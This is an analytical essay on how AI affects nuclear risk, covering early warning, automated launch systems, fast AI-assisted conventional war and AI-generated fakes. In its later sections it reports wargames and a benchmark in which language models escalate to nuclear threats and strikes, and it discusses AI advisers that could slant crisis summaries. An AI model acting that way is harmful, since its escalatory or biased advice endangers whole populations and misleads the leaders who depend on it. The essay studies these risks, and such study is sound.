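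China is an exception, because it did not adopt launch on warning during the decades when its ability to retaliate was doubtful. Russia is hard to classify, since it has one of the world's two largest arsenals but still worries about American missile defences. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats might welcome automation because they distrust their soldiers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their behaviour cannot show which explanation is right.

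### What better detection could do

AI could also make nuclear war less likely by recognizing a launch faster, which would give leaders more time to think. If officers now use five of the 15 available minutes to assess a warning, and software cuts that to two, the leader has 13 minutes instead of ten. That could be long enough for radar to confirm or rule out a satellite's warning.

AI could compare the infrared signal from a suspected launch with records of earlier missiles, or recognise a faulty sensor from its unusual readings. Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms, so catching them early would remove a known source of danger. AI also doesn't get tired, and human error caused the 1979 false alarm. If AI does these jobs better than conventional software at the same price, choosing it over conventional software lowers the risk of nuclear war from false alarms.

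These gains depend on how a state uses the technology. A government that trusts its new warning system might adopt launch on warning for the first time, which would give it a new way to start a nuclear war by mistake. The benefit is probably greatest for the United States and Russia, which already have that posture and each face a large arsenal that produces a lot of data. It is smaller for a state whose rival has few missiles to watch.

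### Perimeter and Poseidon

The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, is the closest any state is known to have come to automating a nuclear launch. It entered service in the 1980s. Accounts differ, but in most of them someone had to activate it during a crisis. It then monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who could send up rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

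Perimeter contained no machine learning, and in most accounts a person still made the final decision. It may even have reduced the risk of launching on a false alarm. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later argued that guaranteed retaliation allowed leaders to wait when a warning was doubtful, because they no longer had to launch before the missiles landed. In the Bayes example, where 99% of alarms are false, the option to wait is very valuable. But Perimeter also introduced a new kind of accident, in which an explosion and a communications failure happened together for some reason other than an attack.

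Russia's Poseidon torpedo has no crew, and Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it running on its nuclear reactor. The lack of a crew matters little if Russia fires Poseidon only after deciding on nuclear war, because no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch either. It would matter much more if Russia stationed armed torpedoes near an enemy's coast for months in peacetime, with software handling navigation and faults. The United States has been more cautious with its new B-21 bomber. In 2016 the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said he wanted the B-21 to have a crew on board, especially for nuclear missions.

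### Why leaders keep the decision

Singer argues in AI Frontiers that no government will hand the launch decision to a machine. Politicians trust their own judgment, and voters would punish a leader who proposed it. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. Autocrats are even less willing to share power, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order nuclear use. AI would also add little, because nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long in advance. Singer also cites the lack of training data and the risk of deception.

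Horowitz's point about autocrats who distrust their soldiers is compatible with this, because a dictator might want machines to carry out a launch order, so that no officer could disobey it, and still insist on giving the order. Singer's argument is strong for a leader who expects to survive the first minutes of a war, but weaker for one who fears dying in them. That fear was the Soviet reason for Perimeter. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for a similar system in the United States.

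A leader might also automate a nuclear threat to make it more believable. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but fear of retaliation would not stop a machine. Handing a machine the decision would be like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

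### Would an automated threat work?

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat, and in the other, an AI system would carry it out automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

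| Participants | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation |

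In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported defying Russia, depending on the version. Participants also thought an accidental launch was 13 points more likely with automation. The first experiment's wording stressed that a computer would make the final decision. The second experiment dropped that line, and the effect on willingness to back down was too small to distinguish from chance.

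The members of parliament were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they did not think Russia was any more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that they thought voters would forgive them more easily for backing down. The sample was small, and nine points represents only about ten people. Each member also read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

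All three experiments leave out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that it is real. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove that its software was running and that it could not secretly switch the software off, without showing an enemy how to disable it. The Soviet Union never tried to prove this about Perimeter, which it kept secret.

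Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that states may be tempted to build these systems anyway. If they are right, the temptation comes from automation and would exist without AI. A simple rule that fires a missile when radar detects an aircraft would remove a leader's choice just as completely as a neural network would, and Soviet engineers could have built a system based on such a rule in the 1980s. AI would mainly change how often the system fired by mistake.

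## Faster conventional war and less time to decide

Most military AI is for conventional war, where it helps armed forces find and strike targets faster. A nuclear state that was losing that quickly might fear for its leaders or its nuclear weapons and loosen its control over launches. Recent wars confirm that AI speeds up bombing, but they don't show that the extra speed made nuclear use more likely.

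### From faster strikes to a nuclear decision

AI speeds up only some of the steps between finding a target and striking it. Suppose analysts need four hours to identify a target, a commander needs an hour to approve the strike, and an aircraft needs another hour to reach the target. Software that identifies the target in seconds cuts the total from six hours to two. To go much faster, the attacker would have to keep armed aircraft overhead or give the commander less time, which would also leave less time in which someone might notice a mistake.

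Faster strikes give the losing side less time to decide. If a government would consider using nuclear weapons after losing 1,000 important military sites, 100 strikes a day would give it ten days to check its losses, talk to the enemy and look for a way out, while 1,000 strikes a day would give it one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a fear of losing so quickly that leaders have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, even to stop an enemy from killing them. Hurried leaders also tend to rely on quick intuition, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 thinking, instead of deliberation.

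A frightened government could respond by delegating launch authority to its commanders in advance, so that killing the leader would not prevent retaliation. President Eisenhower did this in the late 1950s in case a Soviet attack cut off Washington. The temptation to delegate is probably strongest where one person must give the order, as in France, Russia and the United States, according to SIPRI. A government could also adopt launch on warning, which makes errors by warning systems more dangerous, or try to stop the enemy by threatening to use nuclear weapons.

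### Entanglement

The attacker may also hit nuclear forces without meaning to when those forces share bases, sensors or communications with conventional ones, which is called entanglement. Russia's Tu-95 bombers, for example, fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine but would carry nuclear ones in a nuclear war. Ukraine has an ordinary military reason to destroy them, but doing so also shrinks Russia's nuclear force.

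A defender has the opposite problem when an approaching bomber could be carrying nuclear or conventional weapons. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, dropped conventional bombs on Iran's nuclear sites. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, the same flight could have looked like the start of a nuclear attack.

A faster pace of strikes makes such accidents more likely on any given day. If each strike has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting something the attacker did not know was nuclear, the chance of at least one such hit is about 10% on a day with 100 strikes and 63% on a day with 1,000. The number of accidents over the whole war depends on the number of strikes, not their pace, but a slower attacker has more time to explain one accident before the next.

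### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combined intelligence from many sources and recommended targets. It used Anthropic's Claude model for additional reasoning. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

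By comparison, the American-led coalition attacked about 150 separate targets on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War. The counts may not be strictly comparable, and cheap satellite-guided bombs probably account for much of the increase. Many of the targets in Iran on the first day were probably fixed sites, which a large enough staff could have listed in advance without AI. Staff would find it much harder to keep up with AI when targets appear or move during the fighting.

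After the first day, the average pace fell to about 320 targets a day, so software speed was evidently not the only limit. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The war was still going on in late November.

Iran's continued fighting counts against the idea that AI-assisted bombing brings rapid defeat. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over and Iran kept attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

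Other governments may pay more attention to how quickly Khamenei died. A nuclear-armed leader could conclude that the next war might also begin with an attack on the country's leader, and delegate launch authority in advance. No government is publicly known to have done so because of this war. That fear is older than modern AI. The United States opened its 2003 invasion of Iraq by bombing a site where it wrongly believed Saddam Hussein was staying. AI adds to the danger if it makes such attacks more likely to succeed.

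The war also shows how a military can strike the wrong target. A strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not published its investigation. In a war with a nuclear state, a similar mistake could lead an attacker to destroy a warhead store because an old database listed it as an ordinary depot.

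Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors if it simply copies what militaries already do, and that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm. Similar features could flag possible nuclear sites, which might make AI-assisted targeting safer than equally hurried planning by people.

The war cannot show whether a losing state would turn to nuclear weapons, because Iran had none. Israel National News' *Trump* (2026) reports President Trump's claim that Iran would have used one within 24 hours, but the claim can't be tested. The United States and Israel have nuclear weapons, but neither was close to defeat. "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to," Trump said in October, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026).

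### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Ukraine's drone attack of 1 June 2025 is a better test of entanglement, because the targets were part of Russia's nuclear force. Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them near several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten of those destroyed.

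Pilots flew the drones remotely, and Ukraine's security service said that AI took over when a drone lost its signal. The AI may have saved some drones from jamming, but the attack depended mostly on getting the lorries close to the bases. Remotely piloted drones without AI could probably have done much of the same damage, so AI seems to have made little difference.

Russia's published doctrine already allowed nuclear use in response to attacks on military sites that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. A government looking for a reason to use nuclear weapons could have claimed that the attack met this condition. Russia instead fired conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities and made no publicly known change to its nuclear alert level.

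This suggests that a strike on nuclear forces does not automatically lead to nuclear escalation, even during a major war. But Russia still had its submarines, its land-based missiles and most of its bombers. The attack also ended quickly, so Russian leaders did not have to wonder whether the next wave would disarm them. A state that kept most of its nuclear weapons at a few air bases might have reacted differently.

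### Four days between India and Pakistan

Of the three pairs, only India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons. India began striking targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Perry World House notes that the fighting quickly escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. By 10 May, India had hit several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

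That day, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister later said no such meeting had taken place. A ceasefire followed within hours, after American diplomats intervened.

The sequence fits the feared route to nuclear war fairly well: fast conventional strikes, a target near the nuclear command, and then an apparent nuclear signal. But the announcement may have been meant to get the United States involved, and it is unclear whether India chose the base because it was near the nuclear headquarters. AI's role is also poorly documented. Both countries used drones, but India's most important strikes used aircraft and missiles that did not need modern AI. The crisis is therefore better evidence that fast conventional war can be dangerous than that AI makes it dangerous.

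Two wars without nuclear use are also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if each war had a one in five chance of nuclear use, there would be a 64% chance of seeing none in either.

### How many minutes a president has

Faster missiles cut decision time more directly. In AI Frontiers, Singer argues that hypersonic weapons reduce the time to verify a strike and weigh a response from 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. This claim can be checked against *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which sets out, minute by minute, the American procedure for responding to a Russian attack with ordinary missiles.

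| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are |
| 4 to 10 | Officers contact and brief the president |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The order goes out and crews check it |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
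| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

On this timeline the president has seven minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, and *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives a figure of fewer than ten. The president therefore had fewer than ten minutes to decide even before anyone deployed a hypersonic weapon. Singer's 15 minutes is about right if it includes verification, but 30 minutes is the whole flight time.

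These limits apply only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before they are hit. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that a president can also delay a response to get better information. The United States would still have its submarines if it waited, but waiting is much riskier for a country without a secure second-strike force.

### What hypersonic weapons change

Singer is referring to glider weapons, which a rocket carries to high speed and releases to manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) calculated the gliders' flight times using data from an American test vehicle. Their main handicap is air resistance. A glider that starts gliding at 6 km a second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 km.

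At the speeds in their model, a flight covering a total of 8,100 km would take about 26 minutes, roughly four minutes less than a ballistic missile would take on its usual path. A ballistic missile on a lower path would be faster still. If the warning time shrank by four minutes and every other step in Blair's timeline took as long as before, the president would have three minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

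Singer also argues that gliders get much closer before anyone detects them, which is true for ground radar but not for satellites. Ground radar cannot detect a low-flying glider over the horizon until it is a few hundred kilometres away, perhaps two minutes from its target. Satellites would detect the launch rocket as usual, and Tracy and Wright found that older American warning satellites could also follow the hot glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and newer ones for nearly all of it.

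Losing early radar confirmation may be more dangerous than the shorter flight. In 1983, Soviet radar showed no missiles, which was a reason to doubt the satellite alarm. An empty radar screen would be less reassuring to an officer who feared gliders. More satellites would help, but they might share the same errors.

The target would also be uncertain for longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the United States could not predict a glider's path from its launch. China has reportedly tested a glider on a rocket that first enters orbit. Such a glider could approach over the South Pole and avoid American sensors that watch the north, which would shorten the warning more than the glider's speed does.

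Hypersonic gliders do not require AI. Singer says they use AI-enabled navigation and control, but the United States flew its test vehicle in 2010 and 2011, before modern machine learning had spread to weapons. Russia deployed its first nuclear-armed gliders in 2019. Better software could make a glider more accurate or harder to intercept, but air resistance would still slow it.

Older weapons can leave even less time. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines near the American coast would probably escape detection. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow in under ten minutes. India and Pakistan are so close that an ordinary ballistic missile can cross between them in a similar time. In these cases, geography and missile design limit the time to decide.

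### Plans for losing a conventional war

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also sets out a reply to the whole argument: nuclear states already plan for conventional defeat. Many of their scenarios for nuclear use begin with a conventional war going badly, so they have considered how to decide under pressure. During the Cold War, NATO thought it might lose a conventional war in Europe and prepared to use nuclear weapons if it did. Pakistan developed short-range nuclear missiles partly to stop a sudden Indian advance.

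Rapid conventional defeat also does not necessarily weaken nuclear deterrence. A country whose army has collapsed can still destroy the enemy's cities if its missile submarines are safe. Because the submarines would survive, even an AI-assisted offensive that defeated its army would not pressure the country to use its nuclear weapons before losing them.

The reply is less convincing when conventional strikes damage the systems a leader would use to carry out those plans. If the same communications serve tank brigades and nuclear missile crews, an attacker trying to isolate the brigades could cut off the missile crews too. The leader would then have to guess, with less and less information, whether the attacker was preparing to disarm the country.

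Plans for a conventional defeat include using nuclear weapons, so having such plans does not rule out nuclear war. Perry World House reports that the Pentagon is seeking limited nuclear options for managing escalation in a conventional war between great powers. These could give a president an alternative to surrender or an all-out attack. But if AI makes a conventional war go badly in two days instead of two weeks, the president would have 12 fewer days to negotiate before choosing among these.

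## AI advice and false information in a crisis

A language model could influence a nuclear decision without controlling any weapon, by helping to write what leaders read. In simulated crises, language models have often threatened nuclear attacks and sometimes launched them, but the results depend heavily on each simulation's rules. AI-generated fakes have appeared in wars involving nuclear states, though no one has shown that any of them changed a nuclear decision.

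### Influence without control

An intelligence officer might use a model to reduce several hundred reports to one page, and the summary might leave out the report that casts doubt on an alarm. A planner might ask a model for military options, and a hurried leader will probably choose from the model's list. A team could rehearse against a model playing the enemy, then plan for an opponent more aggressive than the real one.

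AI advice is attractive because an American president would have only minutes to respond to a missile attack. A speaker on a July 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, said supporters want AI to find threats and list courses of action faster than people can. The speaker objected that in past near misses, the automated systems failed and people prevented disaster by pausing to reconsider.

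Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, told Axios that AI models were already advising human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). Official rules may not have kept up. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

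### The first simulations

Automated nuclear wargames are older than language models. In the 1980s RAND built one in which rule-based programs called "Sams" and "Ivans" made decisions for the United States and the Soviet Union, as Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline* recounts. If an Ivan launched a missile, an engineer could look up the rule responsible, which no one can do with a language model.

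The first well-known test of language models was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). They tested five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat) in three scenarios, running each combination ten times. In each run, eight copies of one model each led an invented nation for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions. A nuclear attack scored 60 points, other violence 28 and military posturing 4.

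Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The most extreme model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, so governments would be unlikely to choose it as an adviser.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national-security experts and OpenAI's models played the same game, a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive. The models' answers also shifted with the instructions, though telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, so it could not test whether the models were more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

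### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times, and each model played itself once. The models led two invented states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a stronger army.

Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions. At nuclear levels, there was also a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push an action one to three steps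 higher.

In 20 of 21 games, the widely reported 95%, at least one side reached level 450 or higher. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but two of the levels in that range are threats.

| Level | Action | Does it use a nuclear weapon against the enemy? | Counted in the 95%? |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 350 | Threaten the enemy's forces | No | No |
| 450 | Strike a military target | Yes | Yes |
| 575 | Strike a military base in the enemy's homeland | Yes | Yes |
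| 725 | Make several tactical strikes | Yes | Yes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender | No | Yes |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning | No | Yes |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres | Yes | Yes |

In one game, Claude explained its choice of level 850 as "staying below actual nuclear use". A game could therefore count towards the 95% even if it included no nuclear attack. There were probably few such games, because Payne appears to report only three cases of a state threatening a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

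Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, the only such choice in about 650 decisions by the models. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule, after choosing level 725 in one game and 950 in another.

The coverage blurred these distinctions. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 matches, but the scoring does not establish that. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the same percentage to nuclear signalling, which could be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Both sides did engage in such signalling in 95% of games.

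### Why the models kept escalating

The rules rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more aggressive action on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who proposed a ceasefire while the rival attacked would lose more ground than one who fought back. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score included no penalty for killing civilians. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but conceding was also a poor strategy under these rules.

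Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, players learned that the enemy was about to launch a huge nuclear strike and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. In another, losing meant the end of the government and the nation's independence, and players were told that "all options must be considered". All three cases of full-scale war occurred in these two scenarios.

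Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It reached level 450 in one of its six appearances in open-ended games, and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. A player that was losing on the last turn had no chance to recover later, so it had little to lose from a nuclear gamble. But the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, and Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the two effects.

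The models also behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. A government's choice of model could therefore change the advice it received, although newer models have since replaced all three.

### Later tests

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a smaller game about a border dispute between two nuclear states. Their AI players set their own goals and described their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

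This suggests that the objective drove the escalation more than any general tendency of the models did. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training texts that cover coercion and deterrence much more than backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Both could be right if an order to win makes a model draw on the more aggressive parts of what it has learned.

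*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, produced milder results. It gave eight models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the wording and the country making the decision, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

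Every model chose a nuclear attack in fewer than 2% of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and attacks together made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Two of the five options were nuclear, so choosing at random would have produced a nuclear answer 40% of the time.

These results conflict less with Payne's than they appear to, because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A model that used a nuclear weapon on 2% of its turns would use one at least once in 33% of 20-turn games. Payne lists 28 choices at level 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11%, and some of those would be threats.

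The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and not in others. If a model suggests a nuclear threat 15% of the time, an official who asks five times has a 56% chance of getting that suggestion at least once. Someone who already wanted to make the threat could keep asking and show the president only the answer that supported it.

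The country being advised affected the models' choices more than alarming sentences did. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Part of that gap may be sensible, since nuclear doctrines differ. Jensen and colleagues examined some answers closely, and a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy against using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised one model's rate by eight percentage points but had no significant effect on most of the others.

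A model can answer consistently without being cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and chose no escalation more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear attack at the highest rate of any model, in 1.9% of its answers.

### What people do in the same position

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same test, so their results cannot show that AI is more warlike than human leaders. People have also started nuclear wars in simulations, such as Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame described in *Play to prevent* (European Leadership Network, 2025). A majority of Americans surveyed for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

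Real leaders in nuclear crises have been more careful than models in wargames, perhaps because the leaders and their families could die. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But people playing a wargame also know that no one will die, so the fairest comparison would be between models and experts in the same game. The best such comparison, by Lamparth and colleagues, used models that are now several years old.

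### From deciding to advising

The models in these games gave orders that no one could refuse, but other people can reject an adviser's recommendation. If a model wrongly recommended a nuclear threat in 15% of crises, and a leader followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, as the West Point cadets did in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, the model would cause an unnecessary threat in 1.2% of crises. The cadets were only identifying aircraft, so the real rate could be far lower, or it could be higher if the leader had two minutes and no other adviser.

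A biased person could have the same effect. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, told Hirsh that the models behaved like Curtis LeMay, an American general known for wanting to use nuclear weapons. In 1962, LeMay and the other military chiefs advised President Kennedy to launch air strikes on Cuba, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. An AI adviser's aggressiveness adds danger only if it is greater than that of the officer it replaces.

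Kennedy knew LeMay's views and could discount them, but an AI model's advice may sound balanced and still favour escalation. One model could also write the summaries for several departments, and they could then all make the same mistake. If five advisers each had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, at least three would be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five instead depended entirely on one summary with a 20% chance of being wrong, they would all be wrong 20% of the time. A single bad human report can also mislead a whole government, but one model's error is more likely to reach every office at once.

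An AI adviser's errors in predicting the enemy may matter more than any recommendation to attack. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponent's moves were at least 200 points too low 11% of the time. Gemini labelled GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings a bluff just before GPT-5.2 attacked. An adviser that makes this mistake could lead a cautious president to ignore a real warning.

To measure AI's effect, researchers need to put people and models in the same simulated crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes wargames in which players with at least ten years of national-security experience received different information about a rival's AI. These differences had little effect on how likely the players thought escalation was. But the games did not test advice from the players' own AI. In a workshop by the European Leadership Network (2026), military advisers, behavioural scientists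 and technology developers faced a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information. This is closer to the experiment needed. A larger version could give some teams human summaries and others AI summaries, then compare their decisions.

### AI wargames as a planning tool

Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Department of War should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Peters also thinks the risks of taking people out of launch decisions outweigh the likely benefits. The US Army War College already uses language models to write wargame scenarios, according to War Room (2026).

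The main advantage of using models is that researchers can run many more games. An outcome with a 5% chance per game has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 games, but it would almost certainly appear in 500. A human game can take days and needs scarce experts. Its players also tend to act when real leaders would wait, as League and Dawson note. With models, researchers can replay a crisis hundreds of times and change one thing, such as a deadline, to see what difference it makes.

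Leo Keay ran this sort of experiment on several imagined wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Keay's paper for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the models usually turned to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their state was about to collapse. Most of the attacks were limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemate or bargaining. Keay reached similar conclusions about when nuclear use is likely from exercises with human players.

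Running the simulations many times reduces random error but not bias. Keay supplied the models with military doctrine and lessons from earlier wargames, so they may have repeated what strategists already believed. The agreement with the human exercises is encouraging, but both might reflect the same assumptions. The simulations could make nuclear war more likely if they led a planner to conclude that such wars usually stay limited. Proud Prophet had the opposite effect, because its disastrous ending helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

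*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without an auditable case that it is safe to use. The same model may choose a side's moves and decide what those moves achieve. If it overestimates the value of a nuclear strike in both roles, every run will seem to confirm the error. Matlin would use the games to test AI advisers under stress, which does not require the simulated war to be realistic. An adviser fails the test if a small change in wording leads it to recommend a nuclear attack, even in an absurd scenario.

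### False information reaching leaders

A leader could also make a bad decision because the information was false before any model summarised it. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, has imagined AI contributing to nuclear escalation over Taiwan, between the United States and North Korea, and during a NATO exercise in Europe, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). In the NATO case, a fake recording of officers discussing an attack could make a routine exercise look like cover for that attack.

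A fake can do harm even if analysts would eventually expose it. An article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) argues that synthetic videos, intelligence reports and satellite data can overload analysts and shorten the time for decisions. Suppose a team receives 100 reports an hour and can check them all. If someone adds 900 convincing fakes and the team cannot tell which reports to check first, a genuine report has a 10% chance of being checked within the hour. Software that sorts the reports could save some time, unless it cannot detect the fakes either.

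In a 2020 book chapter, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Lin wrote that people rely on quick intuition, become numb to large numbers of deaths, and may let national security override every other concern. This last tendency, called the prominence effect, is one of four biases that McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, considers especially dangerous in authoritarian leaders, whom institutions and public opinion restrain less.

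Another of the four is the illusion of validity, which is excessive confidence in a judgment because the evidence seems to fit together. Forgers could exploit it by producing a video, a recording and several eyewitness accounts of the same invented attack. A leader might treat these as separate confirmations when they all came from one source. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) recommends decision-support systems that allow for the limits of human thinking. AI could help by tracing reports to a common source or listing the evidence that an alarm is false.

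### Fakes in recent conflicts

In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site. It appeared to show him telling soldiers to surrender. The video was crude, Zelensky quickly denied it, and the government had already warned people to expect such a fake.

Better fakes appeared in May 2025, when India and Pakistan were fighting. One altered video seemed to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim. Days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister told the country's Senate that a British newspaper had praised Pakistan's air force as the king of the skies, a claim that came from a fake front page spread online. The claim had no military consequences, but a senior member of a nuclear state's government had repeated a false story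 and may have believed it.

A false story made without AI had already drawn a more serious response. In December 2016, a website published an invented story in which an Israeli politician threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel said the story was fictitious, and nothing more happened. The story was only a few paragraphs of text. Much of the false material in the 2025 fighting was also simple, including old footage and clips from video games.

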